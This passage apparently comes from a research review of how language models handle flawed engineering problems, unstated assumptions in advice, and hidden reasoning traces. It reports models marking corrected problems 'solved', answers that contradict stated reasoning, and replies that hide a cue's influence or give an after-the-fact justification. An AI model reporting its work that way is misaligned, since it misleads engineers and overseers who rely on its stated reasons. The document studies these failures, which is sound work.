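| Two-span steel beam with a settled middle support | A load above the one that collapses the beam |
| Beam on a bed that pushes but cannot pull | A gauge reading that contradicts the calculated lift-off |
| Curved strip that should snap through under a force | A rise too small for the strip to snap |
| Turbine disk in an overspeed test | A speed above the one that bursts the disk |
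| Disk shrink-fitted onto a shaft | A fit that stays tight after a test that loosens it |

Two independent numerical methods solved each problem and had to agree to one part in a million on every graded answer. A separate structural analysis program, OpenSees, confirmed every planted flaw in the first three kinds of problem.

The prompt did not mention that a problem might be flawed, and the models had to calculate without tools. Each reply had to end with a structured block containing the answers and a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". The block also had a field for a one-sentence reason, required only for "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a problem as rejected only if the model chose "cannot solve" or withheld a required answer, not if it just mentioned the flaw.

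They read the replies but not the raw traces, so their results cover only the reasons given in the replies. A model may have noted a flaw in its raw trace and left it out of the reply.

### A beam that lifts off its bed

In one pair, a 7.8 m beam rests on a bed that pushes back when the beam presses on it but cannot hold the beam down. The beam carries 130 kN at 3.7 m from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. With most of the load near the right end, the left end should rise. A rough check that treats the beam as rigid gives the same result:

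- position of the combined load: (130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 = 5.69 m from the left end
- distance from the middle of the beam: 5.69 − 3.90 = 1.79 m
- greatest distance without lift-off: 7.8 / 6 = 1.30 m

The full calculation, which allows for bending, shows the leftmost 2.15 m of the beam lifted off the bed and the left end 3.49 mm up. In the valid problem, a dial gauge at that end shows the same rise. In the flawed version, the gauge shows the end 2.84 mm down, which cannot happen to the beam described.

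Four models handled the flawed twin in four different ways.

| Model | What it does with the gauge reading | Status | Numbers it returns | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Predicts a rise of about 3.49 mm and points out the contradiction | Cannot solve | None | Rejected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Points out the contradiction and sets the reading aside | Solved | The lift-off solution | Noted |
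| Claude Sonnet 5 | Concludes that the reading confirms contact with the bed | Solved | A solution with full contact | Misjudged |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Takes the reading as the movement of the end | Solved | A solution built on the reading | Unexamined |

Fable 5.1's reply is useful to an engineer who reads past the status. Sonnet 5's reply is more misleading because it cites in support of the calculation the one piece of evidence that should have stopped it.

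### Twelve missed flaws

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, rejected 27, 28 and 23 of the 30 flawed problems, respectively. In each of the other 12 of the 90 replies, the model stated the flaw but did not reject the problem. In 11 of those 12, it answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as "solved".

Eight of the 11 were versions of the beam on the bed, and in each the model ignored the gauge and returned the lift-off solution. In two more, Opus 5 replaced an impossible load on the two-span beam with the largest load the beam could carry. In the last of the 11, Fable 5.1 treated a supposedly tight fit as loose and gave its remaining pressure as zero. In the twelfth miss, Opus 5 stated the flaw but used the impossible load anyway, and returned a bending moment of 126 kN·m, which the beam could never have.

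Six of the 11 corrections appeared in the structured reason field, and the other five appeared only in the prose. Software that read only the status would have treated all 12 problems as solved.

AI raters decided whether a reply stated the flaw. GPT-6-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 classified the misses without knowing which model had written them, and GPT-6-Astra settled disagreements. The first two raters agreed closely (κ = 0.89), but all three were among the 14 models tested, and no human expert checked the labels. The finding that 11 replies answered a corrected problem is better supported, because Yang and Wang also compared the returned numbers with the solutions to the corrected problems.

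Half of the 12 misses come from two of the beam-on-a-bed problems, which all three models missed, so the misses are also less varied than they look. But the behaviour isn't limited to the gauge. On a separate set of 20 simpler flawed problems, the same models missed 23 out of 60 and stated the flaw in 11 of those 23 replies.

On the simpler problems, models also gave more replies with no sign of a check. Among the seven models best at solving the harder problems, 25 of 43 misses on the simpler set contained neither a check nor any mention of the flaw, compared with none of 13 on the harder set. The two sets contain different kinds of flaw, which may explain the difference. Models may also check less when a problem looks routine.

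### Solving valid problems and rejecting flawed ones

Yang and Wang measured how many of 25 other valid problems each model solved. GPT-5.5 solved 16 and rejected 28 of the 30 flawed problems. Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7 of the flawed problems. Across all 14 models, better solvers tended to reject more flawed problems (rank correlation 0.70), but someone who compared these two models by correct answers alone would choose Opus 4.8, even though it rarely rejects an impossible brief.

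Opus 4.8 solved the valid version in 25 of the 30 pairs but rejected the flawed version in only 5 of those 25, so lack of ability does not explain its result. Of the 23 flawed versions it failed to reject overall, it stated the flaw in 8, misjudged it in 6, and showed no sign of examining it in 9.

Rejection counts can also be misleading. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems but also 14 valid ones, and each time cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

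### Did the reporting format cause the misses?

"Cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has just solved a corrected version of the problem. The format also required a model reporting "cannot solve" to leave the answers blank, so a model could supply the corrected numbers only by reporting "solved".

To test the effect of the format, Yang and Wang gave four Anthropic models the option "flawed" instead of "cannot solve", and asked them to name the type of defect and give a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws. They also reran the original format on each model over the same period. The table gives results for the original format, then the new one.

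| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (30 pairs) | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 (30 pairs) | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 (30 pairs) | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 (16 pairs) | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The rise in rejections was statistically significant for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. Sonnet 5's zero is partly due to missing data, because six of its 16 attempts at flawed problems in the original format ended without a reply.

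Three models solved fewer valid problems with the new format, 13 fewer in total. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 each rejected two valid problems as flawed, so false alarms can account for at most four of the 13, and the rest must be wrong or missing answers. For Sonnet 5.5, the losses outweighed the gains. It isn't clear why a different status field would make a model worse at mechanics.

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, got a worse result from a similar remedy. He told a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each question "answer", "ask" or "reject" before replying. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, but it shows that adding a way to report flaws does not always help.

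The wording of the status probably explains some of the misses in the mechanics study, but not all. Opus 4.8 had not stated the flaw in most of its original misses, yet it rejected all 30 flawed problems in the new format. A field for the type of defect may prompt a model to look for one. In an earlier comparison on nine pairs, five models gave 43 rejections out of 45, up from 18, when they were told to check the problem and "cannot solve" was kept. They also gave 43 with the new field and without that instruction. Yang and Wang ran these tests a day and a half after the ones that gave 18, so the comparison is rough.

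The size of the effect is uncertain because Opus 5's results were inconsistent. With the same prompt, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 flawed problems in three earlier runs but only 12 in the fresh run. The researchers could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its behaviour varies that much. They did not classify the new replies, so it is unknown whether the 18 new misses also stated the flaw. The 12 misses in 90 come from the three earlier runs alone, and treating them as a stable rate would be risky.

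### Were the models repairing the problem?

An engineer given the flawed beam problem might also suspect the gauge, do the calculation without it and add a note. Eleven of the 12 replies did the same, so they were plausibly attempts to help by repairing the problem.

The pattern across the five kinds of problem also supports it. Yang and Wang found no physically possible version of the state requested in the flawed strip and turbine disk problems, and the three recent models rejected the request in all 36 replies to those problems. All 12 misses were among the other 54 replies, to problems where a corrected version was available. According to the AI raters, the models stated the flaw in all 90 replies, so the difference was in what they did after noticing it. This evidence is only suggestive, because each kind of problem has only one kind of flaw.

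Madiraju found a related pattern in arithmetic word problems. He added a made-up fact to each question and varied whether a model could use it in a calculation. When a question began "Given that Jones was born in Ohio" and asked for a total in dollars, a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the made-up fact was that Jones sold each item for $3, the same model calculated 14 × $3 = $42 and did not mention that the price was absent from the original problem. Four models with up to 26 billion parameters flagged a problem with the question 8 to 30 percentage points less often when they could use the made-up fact. Madiraju also based his results on the models' replies, which he scored using text patterns.

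Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a user's premise can be ordinary cooperation, and he never told the models to reject one in his main prompts. The models in the mechanics study were more open, since they set aside a value the user had supplied and said so. In both studies, though, models were more likely to give an answer when they had a way to calculate one.

A repair can also be wrong. If the gauge is accurate, the beam on site may not match the description. Someone may have bolted it to its foundation, or the heavy load may be in a different place. The lift-off solution would then be correct for the beam described but not for the one on site. The model cannot tell from the text whether to trust the gauge or the description, so it should leave that choice to the engineer. It can do so with a note in the prose, provided someone reads it, but not with a status of "solved".

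### Filling in a missing element

The models at least disclosed the repair in the case of the beam on the bed. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) found cases where a model restored missing information without reporting that it was missing. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software and systems engineering, made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or replacing key words, and asked models whether each definition was correct and why.

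The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of backup elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element. The false version omits "in a primary element". With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 supplied the missing phrase from its own knowledge, explaining that the backup starts when the primary element fails, and then accepted the incomplete definition as correct.

The study tested two reasoning models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 78 cases, both accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. Ejaz and colleagues suggest that broad knowledge can cause a model to miss an omission, because it fills in the missing part as it reads. This could easily happen with an engineering specification. Suppose one requires the standby pump to start "when a failure occurs". A model takes this to mean a failure of the duty pump, explains the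 arrangement correctly and approves the specification. The contractor, who has only the specification, wires the pump to start on any alarm in the plant.

Opus 4.6 also accepted definitions after noticing a flaw. It accepted 37% of the false definitions. The researchers read 50 of the replies that accepted one and judged that in 62% of them the model had noticed the change or engaged with it, then explained it away. The model rejected 83.2% of the definitions with replaced words but only 48.4% of those with deleted phrases.

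The task explains part of this result. A definition with a phrase missing is not always wrong, but the only choices were true and false, with no option for "right but incomplete". The researchers call missing details "a fuzzier criterion". A stricter judge is not necessarily better. GPT-5.2 with reasoning accepted only 3.9% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 66.8% of the correct ones. In 62% of a sample of those rejections, its criticism was accurate but called for more precision than the standard requires.

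Human annotators classified these explanations, which is an advantage over the mechanics study. As in that study, they read the explanation in the reply, because the providers hide or summarise the raw trace.

### When the answer ignores the reasoning

A model that states a flaw and carries on has not always repaired it. In five of the eight misses where Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in a mechanics problem, it still gave numbers for the impossible state.

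*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a simple example of such a contradiction. A multiple-choice question asks what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. In its chain of thought, the model writes that murder does not prevent someone from going to jail and probably causes it. It then chooses "go to jail" as its answer.

In *CausalT5k* (2026), five models identified the flaw in a causal claim in 77% to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases they identified it and still gave a final answer inconsistent with it. For example, a model might warn that some other factor could explain a result and then endorse the claim anyway. Llama 3.3 70B found the flaw in 91.2% of cases but gave an answer consistent with that finding in only 41.7%.

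Medication advice is a closer parallel to engineering because many of its rules apply only under certain conditions. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on pairs of questions in which one change to the patient's details determines whether a safety rule applies. The prompt asked for a brief rationale and then an answer, so the study examined the reasons the models stated.

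The models were better at applying a warning than at withdrawing one. On average, they answered 57.7% of questions correctly when the change made a rule apply, but only 37.1% when the change made a rule stop applying. Among the wrong answers to questions where the rule stopped applying, 85.6% mentioned the changed fact and 69.8% kept the old choice of medication. If both percentages refer to the same set of answers, at least 55.4% did both.

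One question concerns tramadol, a painkiller that needs a lower dose in older adults whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The patient's clearance is 52, so the dose reduction does not apply. The reasoning from Lingshu-32B, a medical model, gives the correct clearance and identifies "None of the above" as the right answer. It then cites the general risk of tramadol building up in patients with kidney problems, and the model's final answer is tramadol.

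The 85.6% figure is weaker evidence that a model noticed the problem than the mechanics result is. A model can repeat that the clearance is 52 without realising that this rules out the warning. In the mechanics study, the AI raters looked for an explicit statement of the flaw. The 85.6% figure also covers only wrong answers, so it does not show how often a model that mentions the change answers correctly. The best model on these questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly withdrew the warning 77.9% of the time.

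The model could have chosen "None of the above", and nothing in the question needed correcting, so neither the reporting format nor an attempt at repair explains the tramadol answer. Hou and colleagues think that a familiar association between the drug and the risk overrode the model's conclusion. A model giving engineering advice could make the same mistake with a rule that reduces a motor's rated power at altitudes above 1,000 m. It might correctly note that the site is at 300 m, then recommend a larger motor because thin air impairs cooling. An engineer who saw only the motor size would have no reason to suspect that the model had already found that the rule did not apply.

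## Which assumptions and dependencies go unstated in technical advice?

Suppose an engineer asks a model how to choose a pump. The model tells the engineer to work out how high the liquid has to rise, add the friction losses in the pipe, and pick a pump whose published curve meets that total at the required flow. These steps are standard, but the reply does not mention that manufacturers normally measure those curves with water, or that a pump moving thick oil will deliver less than its curve suggests.

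Advice like this is well structured but too simple. It names a procedure that engineers trust but omits the conditions under which they trust it. A careful reader could catch the mistake in the tramadol case because the model's output included the relevant fact, even though its advice didn't reflect it, but the pump advice contains no such clue.

### What is a hidden assumption?

Singh, Suman and Patidar (2026), in *HiddenLens*, define hidden assumptions for software requirements. Let R be a requirement. W(R) is everything a competent software architect would need to assume or satisfy to implement R correctly, and E(R) is the part of W(R) that R states. The hidden assumptions are what remains after taking E(R) away from W(R):

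- A(R) = W(R) \ E(R)

A hidden assumption is absent from the text of a requirement, whereas ambiguity and vagueness affect conditions that the requirement does state. A stated condition is ambiguous if people can read it in conflicting ways, and vague if it is not precise enough.

One of their examples comes from a hospital system: "In emergency situations, the system should respond immediately and notify the relevant staff." The definition could sort the conditions in this example as follows.

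| What a correct implementation needs | Wording in the requirement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The alert goes out fast enough | "immediately" | Vague: no time limit |
| The right people receive it | "relevant staff" | Ambiguous: the ward nurse, the physician or both |
| Those people carry a device that can receive it | None | Hidden assumption |
| The network is working during the emergency | None | Hidden assumption |

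Singh and colleagues built a tool that flags unclear words in requirements, uses a language model to propose the assumption behind each one, and asks an analyst to settle it. One rewritten requirement specifies that alerts must be sent within three seconds to at least the attending physician and the ward nurse, by pager and in the app. It still doesn't mention the network, although the tool had listed the network as an assumption behind a nearly identical requirement.

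The tool covers fewer assumptions than the definition because it searches for those behind words it has flagged as unclear. "The alarm shall sound when the tank level exceeds 3 m" contains no unclear word, but it depends on a working level sensor. The tool's F1 score was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a search for vague keywords. F1 combines the share of proposed assumptions that were right with the share of known assumptions that were found. The test data came from a set of 312 requirements with 847 assumptions. The researchers say in one place that the annotation was manual and in another that a language model did it, so the score may partly measure agreement between models.

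The definition also applies to advice. If R is a recommendation, A(R) contains whatever R's dependency coverage lacks, such as the rigid wall in the cantilever example. The list could be endless, since a pump, for example, also depends on the building staying up. In practice, an engineer needs the conditions that could plausibly fail and would change the recommendation if they did.

### A procedure without its conditions

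Suppose a plant wants to predict which pumps will fail if nobody overhauls them, but technicians overhauled some of the pumps in its records. A model trained on all the records will reflect those maintenance decisions, and some pumps will look safe only because someone overhauled them.

In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether language models handle this problem in child welfare, healthcare and employment. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code and explain it. They scored the code and the explanation in the reply, so their results concern stated reasons rather than raw traces.

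In the pump example, X stands for the recorded features of a pump, T is 1 if technicians overhauled it and 0 if they did not, and Y is what then happened. Y(0) is what would have happened without an overhaul. The plant wants the expected value of Y(0) for a pump with features X. One suitable procedure is to train only on the pumps that nobody overhauled:

- E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

This equation needs two assumptions. One is conditional ignorability, which means that among pumps with the same recorded features, the decision to overhaul a pump is unrelated to how it would have fared without the overhaul. For example, 40 of 100 pumps with identical records might be noisy, and half of those would fail if left alone. The other 60 are quiet, and 10% of them would fail. The true risk without overhauls is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. If technicians listen to the pumps and overhaul all the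 noisy ones, but nobody records the noise, the training data will contain only quiet pumps and the procedure will estimate the risk at 10%.

Overlap means that every kind of pump that needs a prediction has some chance of not being overhauled, or Pr(T = 0 | X) > 0. If the plant always overhauls pumps after ten years, the records contain no older pumps that weren't overhauled, so the code has to extrapolate from younger ones.

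In one version of the prompt, Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on untreated cases and explained why. Almost every reply followed this instruction, and the table shows how many of those that did also named at least one assumption the procedure needs. The initial models, run in August 2026, included GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The newer set, from September, included GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

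| Setting | Initial models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 7 of 174 (4.0%) | 54 of 150 (36.0%) |
| Healthcare | 5 of 180 (2.8%) | 17 of 150 (11.3%) |
| Employment | 1 of 180 (0.6%) | 24 of 150 (16.0%) |
| All | 13 of 534 (2.4%) | 95 of 450 (21.1%) |

Much of the improvement in child welfare comes from one model, Opus 5.5, which named an assumption in 29 of its 30 replies. The other four newer models did so in 25 of 120, or 21%. The statistical procedure needs the same assumptions in all three settings, so it can't explain the variation between them.

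These rates apply only to a prompt that dictated the procedure. A model may justify a method less when the user has already chosen it, so it might say more when it recommends the method itself. A language model also did the scoring, and it agreed with an author's own labels less closely on some measures of the explanations than on the code. Still, a user who names a procedure may not know what it assumes. Leaving the assumptions out does not make the code wrong. The 100 pumps would cause no trouble if the technicians had decided purely on recorded features, but the reader of a typical reply would not know to check whether they had.

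### Choices the model makes silently

A request can also leave a decision open, so the model has to make it. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) studied such decisions in generated code. Wu calls an assumption implicit if the prompt does not state it, the code behaves as if it holds, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the program behave differently on at least one input.

Wu gives the example of a prompt for a system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. The code stores passwords using MD5, a hashing method that is no longer secure, where a careful developer would use something like bcrypt. It also keeps sessions in memory without saving them to a database. The program can pass its tests despite both choices. Writing even a seven-line function that finds two numbers with a given sum requires deciding whether to return the numbers or their positions,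 and what to return if no pair exists.

The benchmark contains 180 ambiguous programming tasks with 676 annotated assumptions. Every task has at least two, and the average is 3.8. Most concern ordinary matters such as which inputs the code accepts and how it reports errors. Only 13 concern security or data storage, and all 13 are in the 30 tasks written for the benchmark, since the other 150 come from standard coding tests. GPT-4o produced the list of assumptions. Two developers, one of them the author, checked the assumptions for those 30 tasks and kept 109, so people have verified only about a sixth of the list.

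Code comments revealed little about the assumptions in the code. A method that read only comments and docstrings scored an F1 of 0.225, even when any assumption of the right category counted as a match. On the same lenient test, a combination of two open-weight models that read the prompt and the code scored 0.816. Its score fell to 0.662 when a match also had to describe the same decision. A model that audits code may therefore notice that the code contains a decision about errors but misidentify the decision.

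To link an assumption to the code, the tool searches for words from the assumption's description in the kinds of statement that suit its category, such as exception handlers for an assumption about errors. It then selects the smallest part of the program's syntax tree that contains the matches. Wu counted a link as correct if the lines common to the predicted and reference regions made up at least half of all the lines in either. For example, if the tool marks lines 10 to 13 and the reference is lines 12 and 13, the overlap is 2 / 4, which just passes. The tool correctly linked 56.9% of the 109 verified assumptions, compared with 60.6% for a plain keyword search, which marked looser regions, and 64.2% for a version that used a language model for the linking.

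Wu then reversed one assumption in each program, for instance by replacing MD5 with bcrypt, and had GPT-4o regenerate only the linked code. This changed less of the program than the alternatives did. The average edit distance (single-character changes divided by the length of the longer version) was 0.244, versus 0.306 when the model edited the whole program in place and 0.549 when it started from scratch. But only 83.3% of the programs with targeted changes still compiled, compared with 100% for the other methods.

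Most of the failures were cascading edits. For example, after the switch to bcrypt, the code that rejected a bad password still relied on the old method. One assumption depended on another, although they were listed as separate items. Wu checked only whether the programs compiled, not whether they worked, so more such conflicts may exist among the 83.3%.

### When one choice rules out another

In a larger system, the conflict may lie between products that a designer chose for separate reasons. Sahu, Bothra and colleagues (2026), in *Assistants, Not Architects*, examined how language models handle such conflicts in networked systems. They first had Gemini 3 Pro write specifications containing the facts a designer would need about 11 software systems and five pieces of datacentre hardware, and compared these with an expert's.

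The hardware specifications were almost perfect. For the software, the model agreed with the expert on 11 properties, got 20 wrong and left out 22, though it added some correct ones that the expert had omitted. One of the errors was a claim that Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, cannot work with Linkerd, which manages traffic between services. The claim came from an obscure conflict between two particular versions, but the model left out that condition and stated the conflict as a general rule.

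The researchers also asked ChatGPT and Gemini to design a deployment for a hotel booking application with 18 services. They saw no significant difference between the two and reported on ChatGPT. When told to make deployment easy, ChatGPT mostly repeated the setup in the application's documentation, including Docker and a traffic manager called Istio in its default mode. Kubernetes, which manages the containers, has deprecated its direct support for Docker, so using Docker requires extra configuration. When the priority changed to low latency, ChatGPT switched Istio to a faster mode but kept Docker. The documented setup reflected unstated priorities, and ChatGPT reused part of it in a design with different priorities.

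As an alternative, Sahu and colleagues built Kepler. Experts write down what each system requires and what it conflicts with, and a constraint solver searches for a combination that satisfies every rule and best fits the designer's priorities. In one test, Kepler designed a cluster for training machine learning models. PacketSpray ranked highest for spreading traffic across the network, and RDMA, which lets servers access each other's memory directly, ranked highest for moving data. Kepler chose RDMA but rejected PacketSpray, for these reasons:

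- RDMA requires every server to support it.
- PacketSpray requires every server's network card to have a reorder buffer larger than 20.
- The available hardware either lacked RDMA support or had a buffer of only 10 or 20.

Each product is a sound choice on its own, so advice that justified them one at a time could be entirely correct and still describe a cluster that nobody could build from that stock. Kepler reports the conflict because the solver can isolate a small set of rules that cannot all hold, and a language model then explains them in plain words. The designer learns why the top-ranked option is missing and what hardware would make it possible.

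Kepler can find only the conflicts that follow from rules someone has encoded, so it would miss any assumption the experts themselves left unstated. The comparison also favoured Kepler, because the researchers gave it expert specifications for over 50 systems and judged the language models on a single attempt. The study is better evidence for the value of writing constraints down than for the limits of current models.

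Language models can follow some interactions when a question points to them. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* (Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues, 2025) asked models how parts of a system affect each other indirectly, using a real glass foaming plant and a simulated factory. The researchers asked each question several times and scored only the worst answer. GPT-4o scored 0.95 out of 1, and three locally run models scored between 0.65 and 0.70. All four models are now old. Advising is harder because an adviser has to raise interactions that nobody has asked about.

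### Decisions without their reasons

An engineer who inherits a design also needs to know why someone chose it, because the reason determines when to reconsider it. Software teams sometimes record the reason as an architecture decision. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the code changes and commit messages behind 30 such decisions in three open-source projects and asked them to write each decision. One of the researchers read all 60 of Gemini 3 Pro's outputs.

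Many of the models' descriptions covered what had changed but not why. For one change to the Cassandra database, Gemini listed new ways of recycling, allocating and accessing log files but omitted their purpose, which was to improve the log's performance. A later developer with only that description could remove the recycling as needless complexity.

Lack of space does not explain the omission. Without examples in the prompt, about two thirds of the outputs were between two and ten times as long as the developers' own text. When the researchers added examples of real decisions, about half of the very long outputs shrank to roughly the right length, but the reasons were still missing. Karan and colleagues attribute this to the models not seeing the issue discussions and code reviews where developers usually explain their reasons. The study is preliminary because it covered 30 decisions and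 used a single reviewer.

*Using LLMs in Software Design* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar 2024 finding by the developers of ArchMind, a design assistant, that its decision records could miss system-specific details when the assistant had too little information about the system. Practitioners in the paper's own survey of 65 also reported dependence on project context as a limitation.

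Recovering the reasons for a model's suggestion afterwards takes time. In *DesignerlyLoop*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) watched three designers develop a concept with GPT-4. They report that participants spent 40% to 60% of the session trying to work out the reasoning behind its suggestions, asking follow-up questions such as what assumptions lay behind them. The researchers believe GPT-4 answered with justifications composed after the fact, which may not have been the reasons for the original suggestion.

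### Why did the condition go missing?

Suppose a model recommends a bar without mentioning that the wall bracket can rotate. There are three possible causes:

- Never supplied: nobody told the model about the bracket.
- Supplied and not used: the drawing was in the prompt, but the model calculated as if the wall were rigid.
- Used and not stated: the model chose a stiffer bar to allow for the bracket and did not say so.

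The reply could look the same in every case. If the model allowed for the bracket without saying so, its account is incomplete. If it never considered the bracket, its account can be complete and still have poor dependency coverage. The causes can also combine, as in Wu's example, where the prompt did not specify how to store passwords, so the model chose a method and used it without reporting the choice.

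What a study can reveal about the cause depends on what the researchers compared.

| Study | Comparison | Causes it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | A requirement with what its implementation needs | Never supplied |
| Wu | A prompt with the resulting code | Used and not stated, if the use is visible in the code |
| Zhang and Coston | Replies to prompts with different amounts of guidance | Never supplied; supplied and not used |
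| Sahu and colleagues | A model's output with the prompt and an expert's specification | Supplied and not used, for facts in the prompt |
| Karan and colleagues | A generated decision with the developers' version | Probably never supplied |

Two of these entries need qualifying. Wu's definition covers any assumption that the prompt does not state, even if the model explained it in a comment. The method that read comments scored poorly, which suggests that such explanations were uncommon. Commit messages sometimes hint at a reason, so Gemini may have overlooked some reasons that were available to it.

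The networked-systems study has one clear case of a model not using a fact in its prompt. The prompt mentioned Knative, a platform compatible with the autoscaler the model was describing, but the model's specification allowed only Kubernetes.

Zhang and Coston varied the information in the prompt, which let them separate the causes of unsuitable code. Without guidance, the newer models wrote suitable code in 154 of 450 replies. When the prompt explained in plain language how past decisions affected outcomes and when people would use the predictions, the models wrote suitable code in 448 of 450. They had mostly lacked information about the task rather than about statistics, since 167 of the 296 unsuitable replies without guidance had already acknowledged the problem with the data. Given the same explanation, the initial models wrote suitable code in only 51% to 57% of replies, depending on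 the setting, and did not use the information in the rest.

This comparison does not explain why so few replies named an assumption. A model may have considered conditional ignorability in its raw trace and left it out of the reply, or it may never have considered it. The replies alone cannot show which, because code that trains only on untreated cases relies on the assumption either way.

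## What do readers see of the reasoning, and do they notice what is missing?

If a model recommends a pump without mentioning the thickness of the liquid, the raw trace might show whether its reasoning covered the liquid at all. An engineer who uses a hosted model from Anthropic or OpenAI cannot check, because neither company's API returns the raw trace.

### What the providers return

What arrives instead depends on the model. This table follows the companies' developer documentation from late 2026.

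| Model | Raw trace | Reasoning summary | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 | No | On request | No reasoning text |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | No | On request | Reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | No | Yes, once reasoning is on | Reasoning switched off |
| OpenAI's hosted models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra | No | On request, for at least some models | No reasoning text |
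| OpenAI's gpt-oss (downloadable) | Yes | Not needed | Raw trace |

Developers can't rely on prompts to recover the missing reasoning either, because several of Anthropic's recent models may refuse to include their internal reasoning in a reply. An ordinary request for a derivation produces only stated reasons.

According to a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *extended thinking* page, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the later Claude 4 models returned summaries. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that, for safety reasons, users see only summaries of the reasoning of models like o3 and o4-mini. Vercel, which runs a gateway to other companies' models, still documents the summary option on a page that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example.

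All this describes what a developer's program receives. Engineers at a firm that buys a design assistant built on one of these models see only what the assistant's makers chose to display, which may be just the reply.

### What stays in the trace

Readers who see only the reply miss any reasoning that doesn't carry over from the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) measured how much carries over, using his cue tests on 12 open-weight models. For 10,506 answers that a misleading cue had apparently swayed, he searched the raw trace and the reply separately for keywords such as "professor" or "metadata".

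| Where a keyword for the cue appears | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and reply | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

A reader would have found a keyword in the trace in 88% of cases and in the reply in 33%. When a reply mentioned the cue, the trace nearly always did too. A reader can therefore infer little about the trace from a reply that doesn't mention the cue.

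The cue appeared only in the trace for 94.7% of Step-3.5-Flash's answers and 93.0% of gpt-oss-120b's, compared with 23.7% of DeepSeek-R1's and 19.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's. The rate was highest when the cue was the model's own supposed earlier answer (72.2%) and lowest when it was a professor's opinion (38.7%).

These rates are probably higher than an engineer would see. Many of the replies were a single letter, so they gave no reasons at all. In one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out in its trace that A was correct, noted that the answer key listed C, and replied "C". An engineer who asks for a recommendation will usually get some justification with it.

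The keywords are also crude. "Consistent" is one of the keywords for the earlier-answer cue, but it could easily appear for other reasons in a trace thousands of tokens long. The search found a keyword in over 80% of the traces with this cue. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged nearly the same cases in Young's earlier study, it classified only 35.5% as acknowledging the cue's influence.

Replies that do give reasons are more like engineering advice, and Young read some of them. One question was about catheters in patients with diabetes, and the cue pointed to option D, that these patients get fewer mineral deposits on the catheter. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its trace that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supports option B. Its reply chose D and gave an argument that was not in the trace, that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so leaves fewer minerals to form deposits.

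Young does not report how often this happened. Such a reply is worse for the reader than an answer letter alone, because the new argument looks like independent support. For example, a user might mention that a senior colleague prefers the 20 × 50 mm bar, and the reply might recommend that bar because it is easier to weld. An engineer can check the claim about welding, but cannot tell from the reply that welding played no part in the choice.

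A reasoning summary might or might not reveal the colleague's influence. According to Anthropic's documentation, summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning, but a remark that tips the choice between two acceptable bars may take up only one clause in a very long trace. Young tested no hosted models, so his results can't settle this.

### Do traces help people reject wrong answers?

Even a full trace is useful only if people can judge the answer better with it than without it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on 125 high-school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions. The researchers wanted people who could follow the subject but probably could not solve the problems. Each participant judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance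 exam, and was paid $0.25 extra for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| R1's raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| A summary of the trace, by GPT-4o-mini | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| An argument for the answer, by DeepSeek V3 | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
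| Arguments for and against, by DeepSeek V3 | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

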